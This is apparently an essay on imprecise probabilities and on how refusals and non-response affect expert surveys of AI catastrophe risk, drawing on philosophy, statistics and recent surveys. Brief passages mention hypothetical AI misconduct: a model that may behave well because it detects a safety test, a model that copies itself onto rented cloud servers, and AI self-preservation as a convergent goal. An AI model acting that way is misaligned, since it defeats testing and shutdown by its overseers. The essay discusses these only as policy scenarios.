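Many people prefer I to II because they know how many marbles are red but not how many are blue. They also prefer IV to III because they know that exactly sixty marbles are blue or yellow. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. For someone who picks the bet with the higher expected value, preferring I to II means r > b. Preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, so b > r. The first choice makes sense only if you expect fewer than thirty blue marbles, and the second only if you expect more.

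A credal set fits the situation more naturally. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, the probability of blue is anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow makes up the rest. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can then compare the bets by their worst-case expected payoffs. These are $30 for I against $0 for II, and $60 for IV against $30 for III, so she chooses I and IV without contradicting herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these preferences as common in experiments, though some studies suggest they are rarer than people had thought. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain them differently. In ordinary life, anyone who offers you a bet on an urn may know what is in it, so people have learned to avoid bets with unknown odds, and they bring this habit into the laboratory. Someone who suspects a trick can choose I and IV while having precise probabilities.

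Even without that complication, an experiment can only show how people choose, and many people choose badly. The philosopher Katie Steele has also pointed out that a credal set defends the usual choices only if the person has no precise probability for blue. If the person has one but can't find it by introspection, one of their two choices is wrong by their own standards. Ellsberg's urn therefore shows how someone could act sensibly on an imprecise credence, but we need a separate argument that anyone should have one.

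### When the evidence is too thin for a number

That argument usually starts from evidence. Suppose you know that one coin is fair, and you have seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. A second coin might be biased in either direction, and you have never seen it tossed. If you must give each a single probability of landing heads, you will probably say 50% for both. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that this hides a difference between the balance of the evidence (which way it points) and its weight (how much of it there is). The evidence is balanced for both coins, but it has weight only for the first. With credal sets, you can give the first coin exactly 50% and the second a range.

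At least the second coin has two sides, which makes 50% look natural. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) rejects the case for imprecise beliefs, but presents it well with an example that lacks this symmetry. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? It would be odd to insist on 54%, or on 18% or 91%. Being cleverer wouldn't help, because three objects from such a bizarre bag are very little evidence about the fourth. Elga quotes several philosophers who accept this reasoning. Levi, for instance, wrote that on some evidence a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision.

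Treating every possibility alike does not avoid arbitrariness, because the result depends on how you describe the possibilities. Suppose all you know about a new technology is that it will take between 1 and 10 years to develop. If you spread your probability evenly over the years, the chance that it takes less than 2 years is 1/9, or 11%. But you could equally describe what you know in terms of speed, as between a tenth of the work and all of it each year. Taking less than 2 years means completing more than half the work each year, and if you spread your probability evenly over speeds, the chance is 0.5/0.9, or 56%. The philosopher Jake Chandler has used this sort of example to argue that nobody with a single probability function can be neutral about both quantities at once, though someone with a large enough credal set can be.

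The chance of an AI catastrophe seems much more like the bag than the fair coin, except that experts have to weigh a great many considerations instead of three objects. DiGiovanni describes someone trying to decide whether to work on pausing AI. A pause might give safety research time to catch up. It might also come too early to be useful, or mainly restrain careful developers while reckless ones carry on. After a lot of thought, she doesn't find the two sides equally strong, but she can't say that either is stronger. If forced to guess, she would say a pause reduces the risk. She suspects this guess is arbitrary, and DiGiovanni thinks she is entitled not to believe it.

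Joyce or Walley could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that no method justifies any particular number and still want the official to have a range of probabilities, because evidence that can't distinguish 5% from 10% may be enough to rule out 90%.

Jesse Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that almost everyone accepts some imprecision. If you asked a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and they said 0.50496847, you would find the answer silly. Clifton concludes that the only remaining question is how imprecise our beliefs should be. But you can find the answer silly without accepting that conclusion. As a commenter on the post pointed out, 0.5 and 0.50496847 are almost equally accurate, and the longer number is misleading because it suggests the friend has far more evidence than anyone could have. Even if Clifton is right about rain, the example supports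 only a very narrow range, perhaps 49–51%, and a range as wide as 1–30% needs a separate argument.

The ends of a range can look arbitrary too. If the evidence doesn't single out 10%, it is hard to see how it could single out 1% and 30% rather than 0.7% and 35%. DiGiovanni concedes that any exact boundary is partly arbitrary, but thinks a range is less so than a single number. That seems right for most purposes, but small differences matter when one end of the range falls on a threshold. The ministry's regulation has a break-even probability of 1%, which is also the bottom of G's range. If G would just as readily have said 0.7%, the range no longer shows that the regulation's benefits cover its costs, and the ministry should ask G directly whether the chance is above 1%.

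### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that a person with an imprecise credence has no sensible way to act on it. Let H be any claim you are unsure about, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Elga offers you two bets, one immediately after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

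If you accept both bets, you win one and lose the other, and gain $5 whatever happens. Turning down both gets you nothing, so you should accept at least one. Anyone with a single probability p for H will do this. The expected value of Bet A is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 60%, and that of Bet B is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 40%. Every p meets at least one condition.

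Suppose your credence in H is 10–80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Considered separately, each bet might be good or bad, so it seems reasonable to decline either. But then it also seems reasonable to decline A and a moment later decline B, giving up the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and finds something wrong with each. You could bet according to the middle of your range, 45%, but then you would pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If your evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is surely too thin to justify that price. Under another rule, turning down Bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so you would accept Bet B. But then declining a bet would change your opinion about the weather, even though you had learned nothing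 about the weather.

You could also plan to accept Bet B if you turn down Bet A. To test this, Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has just turned down Bet A, and in the other nobody offered it to her. Bet B has the same consequences for her in both cases, and she has the same beliefs about rain, so Elga can't see why she should be free to decline Bet B in one case but not the other.

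Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) admitted that the argument does not refute one decision rule. Under this rule, you choose the option with the best worst-case expected value, taking into account what you will do next. With a credence of 10–80%, you can see that after accepting A you would also accept B, since both together guarantee $5, whereas A alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. After turning down A, you would also turn down B, because B alone could have an expected value as low as −$7.50. You are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so you accept A. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

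Others reject Elga's premise. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rational person may sometimes turn down both bets. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that decisions made over time support imprecise credences once we appreciate how complicated our intuitions about rational choice are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an argument like Elga's would also prove that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong. Someone might be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, and many people wouldn't consider this irrational.

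The bets illustrate a risk for governments, which often assign related decisions to different departments. One department might reject a programme that is worthwhile only if AI is dangerous, and another might reject one that is worthwhile only if AI is safe, each because the expert's range is too wide. If the two programmes together were certain to be worthwhile, somebody should have assessed them together. This is a reason to act carefully on a range, but it doesn't show that the expert's evidence supported a single number.

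### Learning something can widen a range

The philosopher Roger White objected in 2010 that people with imprecise credences respond strangely to evidence. Suppose someone has looked inside the stranger's bag and knows which of two sentences is true, "the next object is toothpaste" or "the next object is not toothpaste". She writes the true sentence on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. She then paints over the heads and tails markings, leaving the sentences visible, and tosses the coin. Before you see how it lands, your probability for heads should be 50%.

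You look, and the coin has landed with "toothpaste" facing up. That is the heads side if the next object is toothpaste and the tails side if it isn't, so your probability for heads should now equal your probability for toothpaste. If that is 10–80%, your belief about a fair coin has gone from exactly 50% to 10–80%. Had the other side landed up, your range for heads would have been 20–90%. You knew before looking that your range would widen whichever side you saw, yet you began with a precise 50%. Philosophers call this widening dilation. White thinks it violates Reflection, the principle that your present credence should match what you expect your future credence to be.

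The usual defence is that what you saw was relevant. It would have been irrelevant only if your probability for toothpaste had been exactly 50%. Imagine several people who each have a definite but different opinion about the bag. They all start at 50% for heads, and after seeing the coin each moves to their own probability for toothpaste. None has done anything unreasonable, but they now disagree about the coin. A person who can't choose between their opinions about the bag can't choose between the resulting opinions about the coin either. The defence is good, but the result is still peculiar.

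Dilation also explains why the worst-case rule can lead people to pay to avoid information. Suppose you will soon be able to buy, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before looking at the coin, you value the ticket at $50 and would buy it. After looking, its worst-case value is $10 or $20, so you would refuse. If you foresee this, under the rule you should pay up to $10 not to look. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two possible solutions, changing how people update their credal sets and ruling out the sets that lead to dilation.

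An expert on AI could be in a similar position. Suppose a new model passes a safety test, and she can't tell whether it recognised that it was being tested. If it didn't, the result is reassuring, but if it did, the good behaviour may be a sign of deception. Her range might reasonably widen after the test. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave you with a wider range than one witness would, even though you have more evidence. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that an expert whose range has grown between two rounds has made a mistake, or that the expert with the narrowest range knows the most.

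### A range that never narrows

Someone who knows nothing about an event might think that the honest answer is the vacuous range, 0–100%. The difficulty is that she could then never learn anything. Suppose she comes across evidence that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, this multiplies the odds of catastrophe by nine:

| Probability before | After one such piece of evidence | After three |
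|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 88% |
| 30% | 79% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

G's range of 1–30% would become 8–79% after one piece of such evidence and 88–99.7% after three independent pieces. The vacuous range would still be 0–100%, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Leaving out 0% and 100% themselves doesn't help, because however much evidence arrives, some starting probability is small enough to leave the result close to zero.

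Walley wasn't troubled by belief inertia, and thought that a person who starts in complete ignorance should expect to stay there. He also noted that nearly vacuous ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argues that the vacuous range never describes a legitimate belief. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats the problem as more general than people had realised, whereas Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, finds that it doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise credences.

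An expert who says "anywhere from 0 to 100%" and means it literally implies that no evidence could ever narrow her range, and few experts on AI can believe that. The same is true of an expert who says "not zero" and rules out nothing else. Most people who give such answers would become much more worried if an AI system seized control of a power grid, so their real range must be narrower than the one they gave.

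### A best estimate and how easily it would move

Some forecasters recommend instead that the expert give her best estimate, however shaky, and say how much it would probably change if she learned more. She might say, "10%, but another week of reading could easily move me to 3% or 25%." Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence would barely change it. People who believe in precise credences can therefore answer Joyce's two coins by assigning heads a probability of 50% for both and saying that only the first probability is resilient. If you have seen the first coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses, one more head raises your probability of heads from 50% to about 50.5%. If you know nothing about the second coin and treat every possible bias as equally likely, one head raises it from 50% to 67%.

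This advice gives officials a number they can use, along with a warning about it. It also lets an expert who thinks the chance is about 12% say so, instead of blurring it into "fairly unlikely". If a refuser has a best estimate and was only afraid of sounding too confident, a ministry should invite her to answer in this form.

An expert who has no best estimate can still produce a number if the ministry insists, but DiGiovanni argues that a guess made under pressure may not reflect what she believes, and that if she declines, the ministry learns that she had too little reason to choose one. Some forecasters reply that precise forecasts have a good record. DiGiovanni grants that they do better than chance in areas such as geopolitics, but thinks this doesn't settle how precise anyone should be about events unlike any that forecasters have been tested on.

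Resilience also makes no difference to an ordinary expected-value calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resilience can't explain why anyone would rather bet on the fair coin than on the unknown one, since both bets have the same expected value. A ministry that multiplies 10% by $1 trillion gets $100 billion whether the 10% is firm or could easily change. Resilience does matter if the ministry can postpone the decision or pay for research, because a number that could easily change is worth investigating.

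The advice and its critics disagree less than they seem to. An expert who says "10%, but it could easily become 3% or 25%" gives the ministry most of the information in a range of 3–25%, plus a number within that range. That number is useful only if she had some reason to choose it.

### Can a refuser be rational?

The ministry doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle this question. If Joyce, Levi and Walley are right, an expert can refuse to give a point probability because she has judged her evidence correctly. On Elga's view, a perfectly rational person would always have a point probability, but no expert is perfectly rational. He says his argument doesn't count against theories about how less-than-ideal people should act on imprecise beliefs. Miriam Schoenfield defends an intermediate position, that evidence always supports a precise credence but people with limited brains needn't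 have one. All of these views allow a sensible human expert to lack a number, so an official can't conclude from a missing probability that the expert has reasoned badly.

Elga's view doesn't imply that experts ought to agree, because he allows that the same evidence might permit several different precise credences. If so, an expert who picks 5% and an expert who picks 10% may both be rational, and a refuser pressed to choose a number could just as reasonably have given the ministry a different one.

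None of this shows that any particular refuser is being rational. Some refusers will contradict themselves. An expert who gives 1–30% for human extinction through AI, but puts the chance of AI killing a million people below 0.5%, is inconsistent under any theory of imprecise credences. The ministry can catch errors like that by comparing her answers, but J has given no answers to compare. J may have an imprecise credence, a precise one that J would rather not share, or no interest in the question, and the ministry can't use the philosophy to determine which.

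## What happens to a survey when refusers are left out

Statisticians often deal with blanks like the four in the ministry's first round, because people also decline to tell interviewers what they earn or how they voted. They call missing answers non-response, whether someone ignored the invitation, dropped out halfway or skipped one question. The arithmetic is much the same in every case, because any summary of the whole group depends on what the people who didn't answer would have said, which is unknown.

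### When leaving them out is harmless

Suppose each of the ten experts had tossed a coin to decide whether to answer. Some panels would lose their most worried members and others would lose their sceptics, but these errors would cancel out over many panels, so the ministry would lose only some precision. The same is true if experts refuse for reasons unrelated to how likely they think a catastrophe is, such as a general dislike of percentages.

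A weaker condition often suffices. In "Inference and Missing Data" (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Roughly, refusals may depend on things the analyst knows about people, such as where they work, as long as refusers hold views similar to those of people like them who answered. The analyst can then give more weight to answers from groups in which many people refused.

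Suppose F and the four refusers work for AI companies, and A to E are academics. The academics' mean is 3.5%. F is the only company employee who answered, so F's 20% has to represent all five. Weighting the two groups equally gives a mean of 11.8%, nearly twice the 6.3% the ministry gets by dropping the refusers. The weighting improves the estimate if G, H, I and J think like F, but otherwise it just gives F's opinion five times the weight.

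The six answers can't show whether either condition holds. Perhaps the refusers privately think 0.1%, 1%, 4% and 20%. Their mean is then 6.3%, the same as everyone else's, and dropping them does no harm. Or perhaps all four think 40%, in which case the mean of the ten is 19.8%. The ministry receives the same six numbers either way, so no statistical test on those numbers can distinguish these cases. It needs other information, which it could get by asking the refusers a different question, for instance.

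Refusing is plausibly connected with what experts believe, but leaving refusers out could bias a survey's result in either direction. Someone at an AI company who privately thinks the probability is 30% probably has more to lose from saying so than a colleague who thinks it is 0.1%. On the other hand, an expert who finds the whole idea far-fetched may not care to choose between one in ten thousand and one in ten million. Russell and LeCun, who are on opposite sides of the argument, both avoid giving a percentage. The ministry therefore can't assume that its 6.3% is too low or too high.

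### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski suggested starting with no assumptions at all about the missing people. In "Anatomy of the Selection Problem" (1989) and later work, he calculated what the data could still show if the missing answers were as extreme as possible. A probability can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the analyst fills in every blank with 0%, then with 100%, and reports both results. If a share m of the panel refuses and the others have a mean of a, the mean for the whole panel must lie between these values:

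lowest mean = (1 − m) × a

highest mean = (1 − m) × a + m

For the example panel, m is 0.4 and a is 6.3%, so the bounds are 3.8% and 43.8%. The table compares them with the other things an analyst might do:

| Treatment of the four refusers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Enter 0% for each | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Enter 50% for each | 23.8% | 15% |
| Enter 100% for each | 43.8% | 15% |

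The distance between the bounds on the mean always equals the share of people missing, here 40 percentage points. Inviting more experts doesn't narrow the bounds if the same share refuses. With a panel of 10,000 and 40% refusing, they would still be 40 points apart, although a confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing. A survey can therefore have a very narrow confidence interval even when we know little about the people who didn't answer.

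Many people find bounds this wide disappointing. Manski thinks a narrower answer has to come from assumptions, and that readers should see which ones. An analyst can add them one at a time. If no refuser would go above 50%, the highest possible mean falls to 23.8%. If every refuser would answer between 0.1% and 20%, the range of the six who answered, the mean is between 3.8% and 11.8%. Real experts can be far outside the range of any six colleagues, as Yampolskiy is at 99.99%, so this second assumption could be wrong even though it sounds reasonable.

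Bounds can also be put on counts, which may be more useful to an official with a threshold in mind. Four of the six numerical answers are above 1%, the break-even probability of the regulation described earlier. A briefing note could truthfully report that two-thirds of those who answered put the risk above break-even. It shouldn't say that most of the panel does, because the number for the whole panel could be anything from four to eight out of ten.

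### Why the median moves less

The mean depends on the size of every answer, so raising one refuser's assumed answer from 0% to 100% adds ten points to the mean of ten people. The median of ten people is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers when they are ranked. Once the four refusers are at or above F's 20%, those are E's 10% and F's 20%, and raising the refusers further makes no difference, so the median is 15% in both of the last two rows. Assuming that refusers would stay between 0.1% and 20% cut the upper bound on the mean from 43.8% to 11.8%, but it leaves the bounds on the median at 0.3% and 15%.

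This protection disappears if too many people refuse. If six out of ten experts refuse, both middle answers could be theirs, so the median could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The median also works badly when a panel is split into two camps. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Suppose everyone held exactly their group's median view. If two of the worried people hadn't answered, the median of the remaining 20 would be 0.12%, but if two sceptics hadn't answered instead, it would be 20%. The mean would be about 9% in the first case and 11% in the second.

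Even in the example panel, the median moves less than the mean only in percentage points. Its upper bound is fifty times its lower bound, while the ratio for the mean is about twelve. This matters for the regulation with a break-even probability of 1%. F's answer alone adds two percentage points to the ten-expert mean, so the mean is above 1% whatever the refusers think, but the median could be above or below it. If an official chose the median because it is "robust", the decision would depend on the refusers, which it would not if the official used the mean. That isn't a reason to prefer the mean, since F might be wrong.

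### When there is no hidden number

Manski's bounds suit questions about things like wages, because a person who won't tell an interviewer what she earns still earns a specific amount. Nanda, who spoke of lacking confidence in "my answer", may similarly have had a number in mind and withheld it. But G has a credal set running from 1% to 30%, with no single probability in that range for the ministry to have missed.

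If some experts are like G, the mean of all ten experts' probabilities doesn't exist, so it makes no sense to say that it lies between 3.8% and 43.8%. The bounds would also mislead the ministry about what to do next, because they make it look as if patience or a promise of anonymity would fix the problem by making experts more candid, when G would leave a blank even if completely candid.

The upper bound is especially strange because it requires all four refusers to be certain that a catastrophe is coming. An expert who declines because she can't estimate the probability is unlikely to be certain of it. The 43.8% figure describes what the panel's average opinion could be, not how dangerous AI is, but a hurried reader could easily take "up to 44%" as a warning.

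More sophisticated ways of filling in missing answers have the same weakness. In multiple imputation, another of Rubin's ideas, the analyst draws several plausible values for each missing answer, based on the answers of similar people, and repeats the calculation with each set. This is much better than typing in 50%, because the spread of results shows some of the uncertainty. But each set still assigns G a precise probability, based on the answers of people who were willing to give one.

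### Wording and dropouts in the older surveys

People who do give numbers may not always have had them ready either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which was then the largest survey of AI researchers. Respondents who were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 5%. Others, who were asked about the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second median was twice the first, even though the second question is narrower and so describes something that should be no more likely.

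Grace and colleagues' questions about timing produced a larger gap. The researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, their median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limits of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring. Framing effects also make it harder to fill in a blank, because a researcher who might have answered 5% to one wording and 10% to another has no single missing answer to estimate.

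About 2,800 researchers took part in the AI Impacts survey, roughly 15% of those invited. With 85% of people missing, Manski's bounds on the median are 0% and 100%, so anyone who treats the 5% median as the view of AI researchers in general is assuming that non-respondents hold similar views. They may, since most people who ignore a survey email are probably busy, which needn't have much to do with their opinions about extinction.

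The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required much more work from participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear weapons and biological risks as well as AI. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Leaving a months-long tournament isn't the same as refusing to give a probability, and some of the dropouts may have left because of other deadlines. But the final results include only the views of experts who were willing to spend months forecasting existential risks.

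The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which worry about AI is common. The figure for superforecasters was 9%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by the end of the century was 12% among the AI experts and 2.1% among the superforecasters. If worried experts were more likely to join and to stay, 12% is too high for AI experts in general, but the tournament's results can't show by how much.

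Later accuracy hasn't settled whether to prefer the experts' numbers or the superforecasters'. On 38 shorter-term questions with answers known by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, and both had underestimated AI progress. Some answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the tournament's companion survey of the public, switching to a "1 in X" format sharply cut the estimate for extinction through AI, and it also cut the median for extinction from any cause from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

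### Who answers now

More recent surveys still get responses from only a small share of the people they invite. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Only 87 of those respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire. Field asked how strongly people agreed with statements instead of asking for probabilities, so an expert who refuses to give numbers could have answered every question. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

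Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a modest correlation of −0.23). If familiarity with such ideas also makes people more likely to open an email about AI safety, the 77% is probably too high for everyone Field invited.

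The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel deals with this problem more thoroughly than most. Since June 2025 it has asked the same computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers for regular forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the panel recruited them. Narayanan, a co-author, thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy. His co-authorship is consistent with that view because most of the early questions were about things people will be able to check, such as how much of America's electricity AI uses.

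Few of the people on the recruitment lists took part. About 11% of the policy researchers had completed at least one survey, compared with only 3.5% of the industry candidates (57 out of 1,640). Employees of leading AI labs were 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, which Murphy and colleagues defined broadly, were 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a method common in opinion polling. They adjust the weight of each person's answers until the respondents match the invitees on age, employer, ties to effective altruism and several other characteristics. A lab employee's answers count for roughly twice as much as before, and an effective altruist's for about half. The overall results hardly changed, which is reassuring about the first three waves, which asked about subjects like electricity and drug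 discovery. It is less reassuring about questions on catastrophe, where effective altruists probably differ more from everyone else. Raking also can't help if the lab employees who answer think differently from those who don't.

The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did ask about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe as deadly as the one in the tournament, killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the median answers:

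| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Giving people two scenarios partly satisfies those who refuse because the risk depends on what happens first, although the scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, not in what governments do about it. Experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%.

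The institute's summary of these results doesn't give the number of respondents, the response rate or any information about skipped questions. Earlier waves give some idea of how many people might be missing. Across the first three, 339 experts completed at least one survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277, so at least 62 missed that wave. Murphy and colleagues also count people as respondents only if they gave complete forecasts for at least one survey, so an expert who joined for a single wave and answered everything except the question about catastrophe might not be counted.

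Publishing the number of skips would let readers work out bounds on the median for the whole group. Suppose a fifth of the experts in Wave 9 had left the catastrophe question blank. The whole group's median would be the 37.5th percentile of the published answers if they all had lower estimates than everyone who answered, and the 62.5th if they all had higher ones. The estimates at those two percentiles might be fairly close for many questions, and the institute could then show that refusals barely affect its median.

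### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming numbers. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual, and again assuming governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

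Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. That estimate fell to 12% under pragmatic efforts, but the experts still put all 24 risks at 5% or more.

These figures differ greatly from LEAP's 0.08% and 1% for 2030, but so do the questions. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, while LEAP's threshold is over 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report means, and a few high answers raise a mean much more than a median, as F's 20% does in the example panel. These differences could easily account for most of the gap.

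Who took part may also account for some of it. Saeri and colleagues could track the response for 826 of the people they invited, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most experts. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds.

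Most of the missing answers are missing by design. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 120 were eligible to rate dangerous capabilities and just 34 to rate environmental harm. The published 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, allows for chance variation among the people who rated it. If all 120 rated it, Manski's bounds on the mean for the whole panel would be 9.5% and 65.4%. You might well not want that mean, since the other 152 said they weren't experts on the subject. But as Saeri and colleagues recognise, people may specialise in a danger because it worries them, and in that case the published interval is centred on the wrong value.

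Experts who refused to give a rating could choose "Don't know" on the questions about who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They apparently couldn't do so on the most important question, the severity of harm. Saeri and colleagues mention no such option there, and they don't explain in their description of the method what they did if someone skipped the question.

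An expert with no idea how bad a risk might be could still have filled in the form, most obviously by putting 20 points on each of the five levels. That answer gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the study's highest average. There is no evidence that many people did this, but readers couldn't tell from the published averages whether a 20% came from ignorance or from hard thought.

Some participants clearly did give numbers they had doubts about. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, and the severity scale had no category for it. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a judgement about the risk, and Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, quotes another panelist who called a question "severely flawed" because AI had already done substantial harm.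 These objections are on record because the study collected comments as well as numbers. With only the numbers, readers could not have distinguished these participants from the others who answered.

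## Questions that an expert who refuses a number can answer

An expert who refuses to give a number can't answer a form that asks only for a percentage. When the ministry goes back to G, H, I and J, it can start with easier questions and move to harder ones for as long as the expert is willing. A study of threats to New Zealand's bays, *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, used a similar order. Twenty experts ranked the threats, explained their rankings, gave a minimum and a maximum for each threat's impact, and then gave a best estimate. They were estimating damage, not probability, but the order also suits experts who refuse to give probabilities, because one who stops partway has still answered the earlier questions.

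### Reasons and mechanisms

The ministry can begin by asking how a catastrophe could happen and what might prevent it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call this scenario building, and treat estimating each scenario's likelihood as a separate task. An expert can therefore answer these questions even if she thinks no method can justify a probability or doubts her own skill at estimating.

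Officials can do a lot with scenarios alone. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prepare for AI emergencies without ranking them by likelihood. One of its examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. Raters give their reasons first, then score each government capability with yes-or-no answers and three-point scales. An expert could answer all of these questions without thinking about p(doom). So far the researchers have done the rating themselves, for only 13 of 65 capabilities, so their rankings mean little yet.

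However, an official can't tell from an expert's reasons alone how worried to be. An expert who lists ten routes to catastrophe may think catastrophe less likely than an expert who lists only one. Adding detail to a scenario can also make it more convincing, even though it makes the scenario less likely. Jackson and colleagues say that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between policies.

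### Ruling things out

Hardly anyone can rule out a catastrophe completely, so most answers to "Can you rule it out?" will resemble Ibrahim's "not zero". The question is more useful if it names a specific probability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. An official could ask each expert whether she is confident that the risk from AI is lower than that. An expert who says no hasn't given an estimate, but the official can't cite her as a reason to leave AI out of the assessment.

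The British cutoff of 1 in 100,000 a year comes to about 0.01% over ten years. If the ministry's period were ten years, that would be the bottom of H's range, so even H, who sounds fairly sceptical, wouldn't say the risk was below the cutoff.

The level should be a number, because people interpret words like "unlikely" differently. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, measured how closely 1,202 people agreed with an official scale that assigns numerical ranges to such words. People agreed more closely when they saw numbers than when they saw only words, and adding words to the numbers did not improve agreement.

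These questions suit experts whose beliefs are too vague for a percentage. They are less suitable for experts who fear being misquoted, because an answer without a number can still become a headline such as "Leading scientist can't rule out extinction".

### Comparisons with events of known probability

Expert I won't give a range but will compare the likelihood of the catastrophe with that of tossing heads several times in a row with a fair coin. The expert thinks the catastrophe is more likely than ten heads in a row and less likely than three. The chance of ten heads is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the chance of three is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. The ministry now has a range of about 0.1% to 12.5%.

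Since "more likely" means more likely under every function in I's credal set, each possible answer gives the ministry information about I's lower and upper probabilities. If q is the known probability of the event used for comparison:

- "More likely" means that I's lower probability is at least q.
- "Less likely" means that I's upper probability is at most q.
- "I can't say" means that q is somewhere between the two.

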